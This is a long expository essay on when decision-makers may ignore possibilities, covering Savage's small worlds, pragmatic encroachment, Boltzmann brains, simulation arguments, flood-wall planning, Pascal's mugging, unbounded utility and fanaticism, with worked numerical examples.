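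Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, suggests thinking of a small world as something people construct. He treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument that compares a decision to a gamble in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. An analysis that leaves out the strike is then a good argument about umbrellas but a bad one about insurance. It seems better to judge an omission by how it affects the particular argument than by whether the omitted possibility matters in general.

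It can be hard to know whether a hypothesis can safely be left out. *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* lists three kinds of uncertainty that do not fit Savage's small worlds: people may be unable to settle on a single set of probabilities, may not know what an option would lead to in a given state, or may have an incomplete list of states. The last two make it difficult to test whether a hypothesis matters to a decision. Before dropping a hypothesis, one has to know that the options would be equally good if it were true, and nobody can check this for a possibility that nobody has thought of.

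The cancellation also depends on the expected utility rule. Some philosophers think a rational person may be more cautious than it allows. In *Risk and Rationality*, Lara Buchak develops a rule that starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. In her running example, the function squares the probability.

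Under this rule, a possibility that favours neither option can still change a cautious person's decision. Suppose the person can have $1 million for certain or draw one of a hundred tickets, of which ten pay $5 million, 89 pay $1 million and one pays nothing. Let $1 million have a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. The gamble scores 0.99² + 0.1², or 0.9901, and the certain million scores 1, so the person takes the million. Now remove the 89 tickets on which both options pay the same. The gamble pays $5 million on ten of the remaining eleven tickets, so it scores 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, and the person should gamble.

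*Risk writ large* argues that this is a problem for Buchak's rule. As Savage noted, every decision has countless possible outcomes. Someone with a safe million could still fall ill or have family problems. Adding such background risks to the million-dollar choice in one natural way makes the rule risk-seeking instead of risk-averse. A defender could look for reasons to prefer the description without these risks, but anyone who rejects expected utility cannot assume it is safe to leave out what the options have in common.

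### What a decision table can leave out

Theories of knowledge offer other grounds for ignoring a possibility. In a famous 1970 example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a visitor sees a striped animal in a zoo enclosure marked "zebra". The visitor hasn't ruled out that it is a mule the zoo has painted to look like a zebra, but most people would say the visitor knows it is a zebra. On a relevant-alternatives theory, knowing something requires ruling out only the relevant ways it could be false, and painted mules aren't relevant in an ordinary zoo. Such theories appeal mainly because they explain how people can know so much without refuting every strange story that fits their evidence.

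"Relevant" has a different meaning here, since a painted mule could be irrelevant to what a visitor knows even if the visitor had bet on the animal's species. In 1996 David Lewis proposed rules for when people may properly ignore a possibility. One of them forbids ignoring any possibility that deserves a high enough degree of belief, and Lewis added that the threshold may depend on how much is at stake. A person needs some idea of how probable a possibility is to apply this rule, so Lewis's theory does not remove the need to assign the painted mule a probability.

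Weatherson's answer to Dom also relies on knowledge. He thinks people may leave a state off a decision table if and only if they know it is not the actual state. The professor may leave out the vengeful God because everyone knows there isn't one, although it would matter enormously if there were.

Weatherson considers conditions weaker and stronger than knowledge for what a decision table may state. Truth is too weak. Suppose Alice is playing roulette with a $1,000 chip, and the only bet she is considering is on 28, which will in fact come up. A decision table could truthfully state that she will win $1,000 if she bets the chip and nothing if she keeps it. But the chance of winning is only 1 in 38, so the decision table is badly misleading. Certainty is too strong, because people are certain of so little that they could hardly ever draw up a decision table.

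Weatherson accepts that someone who maximises expected utility could answer Dom by including every logically possible state and putting the expected payoffs in the table. But he does not want the meaning of a decision table to depend on a controversial theory of choice. That is reasonable, but a Bayesian who accepts expected utility theory has less need of Weatherson's own answer.

If people can ignore possibilities they know to be false, then what they know may depend on the choice they face. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, describes a game in which a player sees a red sentence and a blue sentence, picks a colour, and wins $50 for correctly saying whether the sentence in that colour is true. The red sentence is "Two plus two equals four" and the blue sentence is "The Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415". Anisa read the date in a reliable book the night before, so she picks blue, answers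 "true" and wins.

Her choice still seems irrational, because she could have had the same prize without any risk that the book or her memory was wrong. If that risk is 1%, the blue answer is worth $49.50 on average and the red one $50. But if Anisa knows the date, Weatherson's rule lets her ignore the possibility of a mistake, and the two answers look equally good. He concludes that she knew the date while reading and stopped knowing it when the game began. This is an example of pragmatic encroachment, the view that practical matters can affect what a person knows.

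The usual examples involve higher stakes. In one that Friedman (2026) uses, Lois sees a long queue at the bank on a Friday and decides to come back the next day, because she remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday a few weeks ago. If it is closed, she can deposit her cheque on Monday. Hiram has the same evidence but much more to lose if the bank is closed. Many people feel that Lois knows the bank will be open on Saturday and Hiram does not.

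Weatherson's rivals also have to accept something odd. Sceptics say Anisa never knew the date, even though she read it in a good book. Others say she knows it and her choice is rational. Weatherson takes the majority view to be that she still knows the date, but that it is irrational for her to act on it when a safer answer is available. Defenders of this view can say that knowledge is compatible with a small chance of error, and that Anisa has no reason to take that chance. A Bayesian would probably find this description the simplest, since only her options have changed.

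Pragmatic encroachment is a claim about knowledge, and it does not imply that the probability of a mistake depends on the decision a person faces. Weatherson originally held that a person's interests affect what they know but not how confident they are entitled to be. He later became less sure of the second part, because it depends on whether interests can affect what counts as evidence.

In *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath distinguish the thesis that knowledge depends on stakes from the thesis that it requires practical adequacy. Roughly, a belief is practically adequate if treating it as certain would not change which option is best. In the umbrella example, the belief that the trains will run is practically adequate because the traveller should pack the umbrella either way. But the traveller doesn't know that the trains will run, since there is an even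 chance of a strike. Practical adequacy may therefore be necessary for knowledge, but it is not enough. People can need good evidence before they dismiss a possibility, even when it has no bearing on a decision.

### Worlds beyond anyone's influence

Insurance made the strike relevant again, but some possibilities seem impossible to insure against. One is the possibility of being a Boltzmann brain, a conscious arrangement of matter that forms by chance and usually falls apart almost at once. Elga (2025) explains in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* that some theories cosmologists take seriously describe a universe so large and long-lived that just about every finite arrangement of matter keeps forming by chance. In such a universe, countless Boltzmann brains have the same experiences and apparent memories as any given person. Someone who divides their belief equally among all these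 observers should be almost certain that they are a Boltzmann brain.

Many people respond that it makes no difference. A commenter on *Forcing anthropics*, an essay about such puzzles, says that Boltzmann brains cannot benefit from rationality and recommends "Optimize for the signal, not for the noise." The formula supports this advice for a brain that vanishes before its choices have any effect. Even at a probability of 99%, that hypothesis drops out of the calculation, as the strike did, and the decision depends only on the remaining 1%.

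*Boltzmann brain decision theory* points out that this does not cover brains that last a second or more and can affect what they experience next. Suppose someone can either enjoy a piece of music for ten seconds or start on their tax return. The music is worth 1 unit to them whether they are a person or a ten-second brain. Starting the tax return is worth 20 units to a person, who will be glad of it next week, and nothing to the brain. If p is the probability of being the brain, the tax return is better by

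(1 − p) × (20 − 1) − p × 1 = 19 − 20p.

The person should start on the tax return if p is below 0.95 and enjoy the music if it is higher, so they need a probability for the hypothesis they had hoped to ignore. *Momentism* suggests that a Boltzmann brain could at least relax and enjoy its next moment, in case it has one.

*Boltzmann Brains and Within-model vs. Between-models Probability* mentions another way to carry on as usual: caring only about long-lived versions of oneself. The music is then worth nothing to this person if they are a brain, so the tax return is always the better choice. This approach is consistent, and it changes the utilities in the formula but not the probabilities.

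People also disagree about what they can influence. Causal decision theorists count only what an act causes. Functional decision theorists think a person should choose as if deciding what every copy of their decision procedure does, wherever the copies are. *Boltzmann brain decision theory* concludes that someone who accepts this view and cares about everyone's happiness might have to put the happiness of Boltzmann brains first, even if they are fairly sure they are not one. So a rule that counts only the worlds a person can influence gives different answers under different decision theories.

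Armstrong (2011) goes further and tries to settle such puzzles by finding the right decision instead of the right probability. In the best-known puzzle, researchers put a volunteer called Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of each waking. Some philosophers think that when she wakes, she should give tails a probability of 1/2, and others say 2/3.

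Suppose that each time she wakes, she can pay £x for a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she buys every time, she loses £x after heads and gains a total of £2(1 − x) after tails. Someone who cares about the total should pay up to about 67p, and someone who cares about the average gain per waking should pay up to 50p. They can agree on everything that happens in the experiment and still bet differently. Armstrong's approach makes the dispute easier to work through, because people can ask what they want from the bets instead of arguing over a probability. But both calculations still give heads and tails a weight of 1/2 each.

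Deciding not to act on a hypothesis is also different from believing it is false. One reader of Yudkowsky's *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann brains* argued that it is "instrumentally irrational" to believe one is a Boltzmann brain, since the belief helps neither brains nor people. Yudkowsky replied that deciding it is useful to believe you will win the lottery does not make you win. Another reader said that they simply cared more about versions of themselves in orderly worlds and felt no need to explain why they saw an orderly world. Yudkowsky again answered that preferences don't control what people see. This seems right, because good reasons to plan for an orderly future are not evidence that the future will be orderly.

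There is some evidence, though. Yudkowsky argues that most Boltzmann brains would have chaotic experiences, so an orderly experience counts heavily against any theory on which most observers are such brains. Elga uses the example of a drug called Labelscramble to show that a possibility that undermines someone's evidence can still gain or lose probability. Someone swallows a pill and then reads on the bottle's label that it makes people hallucinate random text on labels. A stable opinion may seem impossible, because trusting the label means believing that one's eyes are unreliable.

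Elga replies that the answer depends on how probable the experience was under each hypothesis. Suppose the drug produces a hundred random letters, while a mislabelled bottle always carries the name of a real drug. There are more than 10¹⁴¹ strings of a hundred letters, and nearly all are gibberish. A readable label is therefore strong evidence that the person did not take Labelscramble, even though something odd is going on. The same reasoning applies to Boltzmann brains if their experiences vary as widely as the random labels. But Elga warns that his treatment assumes a disputed rule for updating beliefs about who and where one is.

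Pruss (2022), in *Boltzmann brain blackouts*, proposes a simpler test. Most Boltzmann brains would quickly run out of oxygen, so a theory on which they greatly outnumber ordinary brains predicts that you will black out in a moment. If you wait and don't black out, you have evidence against the theory. A reader objected that a brain could have formed just now, with a false memory of having waited. Pruss answered that most of such a brain's life would be a slow decline, so it should already be fading. This reply helps, but the test still depends on trusting your memory of the last few seconds, so it cannot convince someone who doubts even that memory.

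Someone could instead assign a prior of zero, or very close to it, to theories on which most observers are Boltzmann brains. If the prior were exactly zero, then again no evidence could raise the probability of these theories. A very low prior avoids that problem, but it needs a better justification than that the theories are useless for planning.

### Planning for the worlds where it matters

Simulation arguments raise a similar question with more practical consequences. *A Stranger Priority* (Carlsmith, 2022) defends the claim that people should be highly confident of at least one of two things: that simulated beings of certain kinds do not greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, or that we are simulated ourselves. Someone might ignore the second possibility because life in a simulation would look the same.

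Carlsmith thinks the possibility that we live in a simulation could matter a great deal to people who want to do as much good as possible. Some of them prioritise the distant future because they believe humanity is at the start of a civilisation that could last for ages and spread through space. If we live in a simulation, that future may never come. Suppose one project would help 10 people today whether or not they are simulated, and another would help 15 people in the distant future, but only if this is not a simulation. The second project is better only if the probability of a simulation is below 1/3. A donor who ignored simulations because nothing lasting can come of them would choose the second project however high that probability was.

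Planners often concentrate on scenarios in which their work could change the outcome and set aside those in which success or failure is certain. This is a good way to decide what to study. But a plan usually has downsides in every scenario, so planners still need the probabilities of the scenarios they set aside.

Suppose a town is considering a flood wall that would cost £10,000. The wall would be useless if the river stayed low, and the highest floods would pour over it.

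| River level | Probability | Damage the wall would prevent | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 metres | 0.70 | £0 | £0 |
| 3 to 4 metres | 0.20 | £10,000 | £2,000 |
| 4 to 5 metres | 0.08 | £40,000 | £3,200 |
| Above 5 metres | 0.02 | £0 | £0 |

The wall would prevent £5,200 of damage on average, so it is not worth the price. But if the planners consider only the two river levels at which the wall helps, they will divide £5,200 by 0.28, the combined probability of those levels, get an average benefit of about £18,600, and build the wall. The other levels matter even though the wall prevents no damage at them, because the town has to pay for the wall whatever the river does.

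The products in the last column are a better guide. The level from 4 to 5 metres accounts for about 62% of the wall's expected benefit, although its probability is only 8%. Engineers may well spend most of their time studying floods of that size, but they would be wrong to expect one.

The mistake grows if people repeat it. If a planner sets aside a hopeless scenario with a probability of 1/2, then twice more sets aside half of the remaining probability, the final plan covers circumstances with a probability of only 1/8. The planner may also be wrong about which scenarios are hopeless. A slightly taller wall might hold back a flood above 5 metres, but the town will find this out only if somebody studies the floods that seemed beyond its control.

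## What if an unlikely possibility carries enormous stakes?

Multiplying probabilities by stakes works well for the flood wall because a town's possible losses are limited. If the stakes have no limit, one very unlikely possibility can outweigh all the others combined.

Solomonoff's prior, which halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit in its description, doesn't prevent this, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑3 means 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 means 3 to the power of 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Then 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s. It has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms, yet a short program can calculate it. A hypothesis about 3↑↑↑3 people may therefore take only a few more bits to describe than a similar one about a thousand people.

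### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and claims to have magic powers from outside the simulation we live in. The stranger threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if the victim refuses. This story has many parts, so its description might take a thousand bits, which would give it a weight of about one in 10³⁰¹. But dividing 3↑↑↑↑3 by 10³⁰¹ barely reduces it, so someone who wants to minimise expected deaths should apparently pay. Most people would laugh at the threat, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI that followed the calculation would take it seriously.

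The prior can offset the stakes when the numbers are smaller. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers a stranger who offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. If the story takes more than 332 bits to describe, its weight is below one in a googol, and the offer is worth less than one life. For an offer of a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol) to be worth that little, the story would have to take more than a googol bits to describe, and it is clearly much shorter than that.

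In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson describe the philosopher Nick Bostrom's retelling of the story, with Blaise Pascal as the victim. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happiness in exchange for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will keep the promise is one in 10 quadrillion, so the promise is worth 100 happy days to him and he hands over the wallet. Yudkowsky thinks these numbers are too small to show the real problem, since he would give the promise a lower probability.

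The mugger could reply that a fallible person shouldn't be so sure, since nobody could make a googolplex statements and expect to be wrong only once. Yudkowsky agrees, but points out that this can't justify raising the probability of every strange story, because the probabilities of the competing stories would then add up to more than one.

Pascal could also assign lower probabilities to larger promises. In Hiller and Hasan's (2023) dialogue *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, he puts the chance of receiving x happy days at less than one in x million, so no single promise is worth even a millionth of a day. The mugger then says his boss has arranged for 2ˣ others to make the same promise. Pascal can choose probabilities that shrink even faster, but he admits his only reason for doing so is to keep his wallet.

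### Sums that never settle

Hájek and Jackson point out that the problem arises even without a mugger. Any stranger might have such powers and might reward a gift, so the same calculation seems to favour giving money to strangers. A reasoner who gives some weight to every computable hypothesis already gives some weight to all these stories before hearing them.

*The trouble with unbounded utility functions* describes a program that reproduces everything you have observed and then creates m↑↑↑m long and happy lives, where m can be any whole number. The program has a fixed part of C bits and needs about 2 log₂ m more bits to specify m, so its weight is roughly 2⁻ᶜ/m². Even if it created only m³ lives, it would contribute about 2⁻ᶜ × m lives to the expected total. These contributions grow with m, so their sum has no limit.

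Hypotheses with tiny weights can hardly affect an averaged prediction, because every hypothesis gives the next observation a probability between 0 and 1. Utilities need not stay within any such range, so the same hypotheses can have a large effect on expected utility.

The problem does not depend on these particular programs, as de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved. Suppose a box turns each whole number we put into it into another. We have tested some inputs and want the expected utility of a new one, k. Our hypotheses include every computable rule that fits the tests. Each has a weight at least as large as some positive amount that a program can calculate. Our utility function is computable and has no limit. The proof has four steps:

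1. List all possible programs, and let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n gives for k. For any computable rule f, B(n) is greater than f(n) for infinitely many n. Otherwise, adding a constant to f would give a computable rule F that was always above B. But a program can look up its own position p in the list and output F(p), so B(p) must be at least F(p), which is a contradiction.
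2. Turn each program that gives an output for k into a hypothesis about the box. The hypothesis matches every test so far, and for k it predicts an outcome whose utility, positive or negative, is at least as large as the program's output.
3. The weights of these hypotheses can't shrink faster than 1/q(n) for some computable rule q. By the first step, B(n) is greater than q(n) infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have utilities that more than make up for their small weights.
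4. Each of these hypotheses adds at least 1 to the expected utility or subtracts at least 1 from it. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot settle on a finite total.

More data would not help, because the hypotheses in the second step fit any finite set of tests. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that keeps acting and observing. If the agent's utility function is computable and has no upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every plan it could follow is undefined. This version assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc compares to caring about your perception of your family rather than about your family.

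Comparing two options directly doesn't remove the problem. Hypotheses that treat the options alike cancel out, but a program can also create a vast number of lives only if you pay the stranger, or only if you don't, so the differences between the options grow without limit too.

De Blanc suggests a few solutions. One is to consider fewer hypotheses, though this means giving zero weight to some that fit the data. Another is to use a utility function that no program can compute. For example, if the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that prints it, utility has no limit but its expected value is finite. But few people want a life that is as hard to compress as possible, so most have looked for other solutions.

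### Do opposite possibilities cancel?

The best-known reply to such arguments goes back to debates about Pascal's wager. In the seventeenth century, Pascal argued that people should wager on God, for instance by trying to believe, because they would gain an infinite reward if God exists and gain or lose only something finite if not. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so wagering on God has the higher expected utility.

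According to the many-gods objection, other gods might reward other choices. Yudkowsky mentions a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven. If that god is possible, belief and atheism both have infinite expected utility, so comparing their expected utilities gives no reason to prefer either.

Hájek and Jackson describe a problem that arises even with one god. Someone who decides to wager on God only if they win a million-ticket lottery also has infinite expected utility, because a millionth of infinity is still infinite. A defender of the wager can reply that a 90% chance of heaven is obviously better than a 10% chance. That seems right, but it also weakens the many-gods objection, because if the size of the probability matters, Professor God cancels the Christian god only if the two are equally probable.

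Hiller and Hasan apply the many-gods objection to the mugger. Perhaps another being will give Pascal the same reward for keeping his wallet. He thought of a reward for handing it over only because the mugger mentioned one. Once he notices that a reward for keeping it is equally likely, he can ignore both possibilities.

Yudkowsky rejects this reply because the two probabilities would have to balance almost perfectly. Suppose paying has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of bringing 10¹⁰⁰ happy days, and refusing has a chance smaller by 10⁻⁴⁰. The gap is only a ten-billionth of either probability, but it makes paying better by an expected 10⁶⁰ days. The mugger's promise is evidence about which choice will bring the reward, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had no effect on the balance.

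Hiller and Hasan answer that the promise may count against the mugger, since someone with such powers would probably not need Pascal's wallet. This could make refusing the better choice. But the decision would still depend on a tiny difference between two tiny probabilities, and it might be reversed by whatever the mugger says next.

An exact balance is more plausible when we have no evidence about which way an effect will go. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, calls these simple cases. Someone who stops to help an old woman across a road delays her and many other people by a few seconds. This will probably change which children some couples conceive, and so everything those children and their descendants do. Greaves points out that we have no reason to expect these effects to fade over time or to cancel out in reality. With 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be one unit good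 or one unit bad, the average imbalance is about 80 units, and it grows with the number of effects.

The expected values can still cancel. Helping the woman might lead to the birth of a future tyrant, but so might walking past her, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. If we give the two possibilities equal probability, only the foreseeable benefit of helping her remains. The philosopher James Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference. Greaves thinks the principle is much less of a problem here than Lenman supposes. The two possibilities differ only in which act leads to which effect, so it is hard to see how else to divide the probability between them.

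In complex cases, we have specific reasons to expect lasting effects in both directions, but no clear way to weigh them. For example, saving children's lives may raise or lower a country's later population, and a larger population may be better or worse for the people in it. Greaves thinks the principle of indifference doesn't apply to such cases, so we may be clueless about what is best. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Even if the distinction holds, the mugger's victim seems to face a complex case, because the promise and the motive for lying are both specific evidence.

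### A limit on utility

If utility has an upper and a lower limit, expected utility always converges, because it is an average of numbers between those limits. A low enough upper limit also protects people from Pascal's mugging. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of someone who values no reward at more than 20 billion units. They would give up 20 units only if the chance of getting the reward was better than one in a billion.

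The same notes raise the objection that an immortal being might eventually reach its utility limit, find every further pleasure worthless, and stop moving. This objection holds only if the being can reach the limit. If n happy years have a utility of n/(n + 1,000), every extra year adds some utility, but the total never reaches the limit of one.

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) raises a more difficult objection, developed from one by the philosopher Derek Parfit. If utility has an upper limit, the right choice can depend on remote events that nobody can affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Suppose a world with n good lives has utility n/(n + 1,000), and we can either save 500 people for certain or take a 50% chance of saving 1,200.

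| Other good lives in history | Expected utility of saving 500 for certain | Expected utility of an even chance of saving 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.273 |
| 10,000 | 0.9130 | 0.9136 |

We should save the 500 if there have been no other good lives, but gamble if 10,000 ancient Egyptians had good lives. It would be strange for a decision about sending out lifeboats to depend on how many ancient Egyptians had good lives.

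A defender could apply the formula only to the lives an act adds, so that the Egyptians don't matter. But then the answer depends on what counts as a single rescue, since saving 1,000 people in one rescue is worth 0.5, while saving 500 in each of two rescues is worth 0.67 in total. A limit is also easier to accept for one person's own happiness than for the number of lives saved, because the billionth person in danger has as much to lose as the first.

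A limit also doesn't guarantee that there is a best plan. Suppose pressing a button on day n is worth 1 − 1/(n + 1), and never pressing it is worth nothing. Waiting another day is always better, but waiting forever is the worst plan. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar case to show why an agent's utility function also has to be continuous, which rules out this sudden drop in value when the wait becomes infinite.

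### A penalty for influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the mugger's story should become less probable as the number of people at stake increases. If the fate of N people depends on one person's choice, only about one person in N can be in that position. Somebody who doesn't know who they are should assign a probability of about 1/N to being that person. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. With the penalty, an unsupported promise to save N lives has an expected value of about one life, however large N is.

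The penalty works only with a simplicity prior. With the penalty alone, the hypotheses that you can save N lives, N + 1 lives and so on would each contribute about one life, so their sum would still be infinite. If we also multiply each hypothesis's weight by 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the number of bits needed to describe it, each contributes about 2⁻ᴸ lives, and their sum is at most about one.

Yudkowsky noticed a serious problem with the penalty. Suppose the mugger promises to save a googolplex lives, then tears open the sky to reveal a giant image of himself at a keyboard. Overcoming odds of a googolplex to one would take more than a googol bits of evidence, far more than anyone's senses could take in, so the victim would have to keep believing that the promise was false. Similarly, a physicist would have to reject a simple theory of dark energy that fitted all the data if the theory implied that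 we could have a googolplex descendants.

The victim can still act on the evidence. Suppose the victim is a billion times more likely to see the torn sky if the mugger is telling the truth.

| Lives promised | Prior | Posterior | Expected lives saved by paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | about 10⁻¹¹ | about a billion |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | about 10⁻⁹¹ | about a billion |
| A googolplex | One in a googolplex | A billion in a googolplex | About a billion |

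The victim pays because the evidence is strong, and the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. But the victim is still practically certain that paying will do no good, which makes Yudkowsky uneasy. If he saw the sky open, he would rather conclude that he had been wrong to give the story such a tiny prior. No one has worked out everything their assumptions imply, so evidence for something they considered practically impossible is a good reason to check their reasoning. He adds that a mugger has to produce this evidence, and that asking him to imagine it isn't enough.

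*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* raises another worry, that the penalty would make people far too doubtful about ordinary influence. Fixing global warming could affect billions or trillions of future people, so we would have to start out thinking we almost certainly couldn't do anything about it. Yudkowsky's figures suggest that everyday evidence can overcome such a prior. Suppose the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and depends on the roughly 10¹¹ people who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of those people at about 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Looking around a room can provide that much, unless later civilisations run huge numbers of simulations of rooms like it.

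The penalty is harder to justify in an infinite universe, where infinitely many people could each affect N others and "one person in N" has no clear meaning. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* raises the further difficulty that a mugger could threaten N creatures that can suffer but never make decisions, so the person being mugged could not have been one of them. Yudkowsky suggests counting all the points in a network of causes and effects, not just people. That would cover these creatures, but it is less clear why a person should reason as if they were a random point in such a network.

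### Rounding down to zero

A simpler solution is to ignore any possibility whose probability is below some threshold. The French naturalist Buffon suggested this in the eighteenth century, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it more recently.

Ignoring every risk below some threshold is a problem because we can divide a large risk into small ones. A risk of 1 in 100 per century is about 1 in 5 billion per minute. If we ignored risks below one in a billion, we would take precautions when considering the whole century but never when considering one minute at a time.

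They could add up all the minutes before applying the threshold. This solves the problem for a single kind of disaster but leaves open which other possibilities belong in the same group. If the victim of a mugging adds up every story in which giving money to a stranger brings a vast reward, the total may be above the threshold even though each story is below it.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives another way to exploit someone who uses a threshold. Suppose a person ignores any probability of 1/20 or less. A friend offers to roll a twenty-sided die, paying them a penny for any number from 1 to 19 and taking everything they own for a 20. The person will think they can't lose. If the friend suggests twenty rolls, the person might notice that the chance of at least one 20 is about 64%, and refuse. But even a single roll is a terrible bet, because a penny is not worth a 5% chance of losing everything.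 Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the friend can use a die with more sides.

Smith allows the threshold to differ from one gamble to another. Wilkinson notes that on Smith's preferred interpretation, when a gamble has finitely many outcomes, the threshold is lower than the probability of the least likely one, so no outcome is ignored. This avoids the problem with the die, but it also means the victim can't ignore the chance that the mugger will keep the promise, because that gamble has only two outcomes.

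### Ignoring the far-fetched

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two offers. In the first, a shifty stranger asks for your pocket change and promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension with a magic spell. In the second, a warlord is holding back medicine that would save millions of children. She will release it in exchange for your pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Kaczmarek would walk away from the stranger but accept the warlord's offer, even if both had the same expected value. No probability threshold can explain this difference if the two chances are about equally small.

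He explains this by arguing that people are allowed to ignore outlandish possibilities. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but it fits what we know about weather. A magic spell that worked across dimensions would force us to abandon our whole understanding of the world. Martin Smith has independently proposed a rule for ignoring minor risks that also depends on how far-fetched they are rather than how improbable. Kaczmarek thinks the two would disagree about whether people are allowed to ignore the chance of snow.

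He first considers a rule that lets people ignore any outcome too different from their best picture of the world. The rule fails when they are unsure which picture is best. Suppose a physicist thinks two theories of quantum gravity are equally likely. A device in her garage would destroy the world if the first is true, but if the second is true it would do nothing, and the destruction of the world would be outlandish. If she averages how outlandish the disaster is under the two theories, it may seem outlandish enough to ignore, although it has a probability of one half.

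Averaging strangeness across theories can also go wrong. Suppose two theories each have a probability of 49%, and a third has a probability of 2%. Outcome A is quite normal under the first theory but absurd under the second, and outcome B is the reverse. Outcome C is moderately strange under both and normal only under the third theory. C could then have the lowest average strangeness. If A and B were just over the limit, people could ignore them and treat C as certain.

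Kaczmarek therefore changes the rule so that an outcome is outlandish only if the theories on which it occurs have very little combined probability. The physicist can't ignore the disaster, because one of her leading theories predicts it. The rule also handles risks divided into minutes, because dividing up the time doesn't change which theories predict the disaster. If the stranger really performed magic, theories that allow magic would become more probable, and people could no longer ignore them.

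But the new rule is still a probability threshold, applied to theories instead of outcomes. If an unpopular theory predicted a catastrophe that we could prevent for a penny, the rule would allow us to keep the penny. Kaczmarek can reply that his rule permits people to ignore outlandish possibilities but doesn't require them to. That makes the rule less harsh, but it also means that paying the stranger isn't irrational.

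### Letting tiny probabilities decide

Wilkinson thinks we should let tiny probabilities govern our choices if the stakes are high enough. In his main example, a donor has $2,000, which could pay for bed nets that are certain to save one person from malaria. The money could instead support research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the distant future, with a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that, for any guaranteed finite good and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite good such that having that probability of getting it is better than having the guaranteed one.

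He doesn't rely on the rule that people should maximise expected value. One of his arguments uses a chain of choices that each seem reasonable. For instance, a 99.9% chance of saving a thousand people seems better than saving one for certain. We could then make similar trades, each time reducing the probability by a thousandth of its value and multiplying the number of people by a thousand. After 100,000 trades, the probability of saving anyone would be less than one in 10⁴³. If each trade is an improvement, and a series of improvements always leads to something better, then the final gamble is better than saving one person for certain.

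To avoid this conclusion, someone has to refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face other problems, such as the dependence on ancient Egypt and an absurd sensitivity to very small changes in probability.

He also thinks we should distrust the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether the chance of a false match was one in 100 or one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These findings are a good reason to distrust our sense of how large a small risk is. But someone who refuses to sacrifice a billion lives for a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ may understand the numbers, so the findings are a weaker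 reason to make that sacrifice.

Accepting fanaticism doesn't settle whether to pay the mugger. Wilkinson's definition compares two options with known probabilities and finite values. A reasoner who gives weight to every computable hypothesis and sets no limit on utility still faces de Blanc's undefined sums. For every unlikely reason to pay, there may be an even less likely reason to refuse that has higher stakes.

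A *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a middle position called permissivism. On this view, there may be no fact about whether a tiny chance of a vast good is better or worse than a modest good, so people may choose either. Permissivism is less demanding than fanaticism and avoids some of the problems with rejecting it, but it gives little guidance to a donor choosing between charities.

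### Where low estimates come from

In *Beware Pascal's Scams*, computer scientist Nick Szabo warns that low probability estimates in real life usually reflect poor evidence rather than known odds like those of a lottery. If the odds were known, a one in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion would be worth nearly $1 million of effort to someone who didn't mind risk.

Poor evidence alone doesn't change an expected value. Suppose an investor thinks a scheme has a 10% chance of being feasible and, if feasible, a 1% chance of earning $1 billion. The overall chance of earning $1 billion is one in 1,000, as in the lottery. If the scheme costs $900,000, the expected profit is $100,000.

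Unlike someone buying a lottery ticket, the investor may be able to improve the estimate first, as the traveller could by phoning the union about the strike. If a $10,000 study could show whether the scheme is feasible, paying for it and investing only if the answer is yes would raise the expected profit to $900,000.

Szabo was criticising people who expect a technological singularity, in which advanced technology suddenly transforms the world. One reader replied that the Singularity Institute, a group worried about dangers from AI, argued that the risks were quite probable and did not ask for money on the basis of tiny chances. Another said that enormous consequences don't by themselves make it unlikely that anyone can influence them. These replies are fair, because Szabo's warning applies only to probability estimates that are both low and poorly supported.

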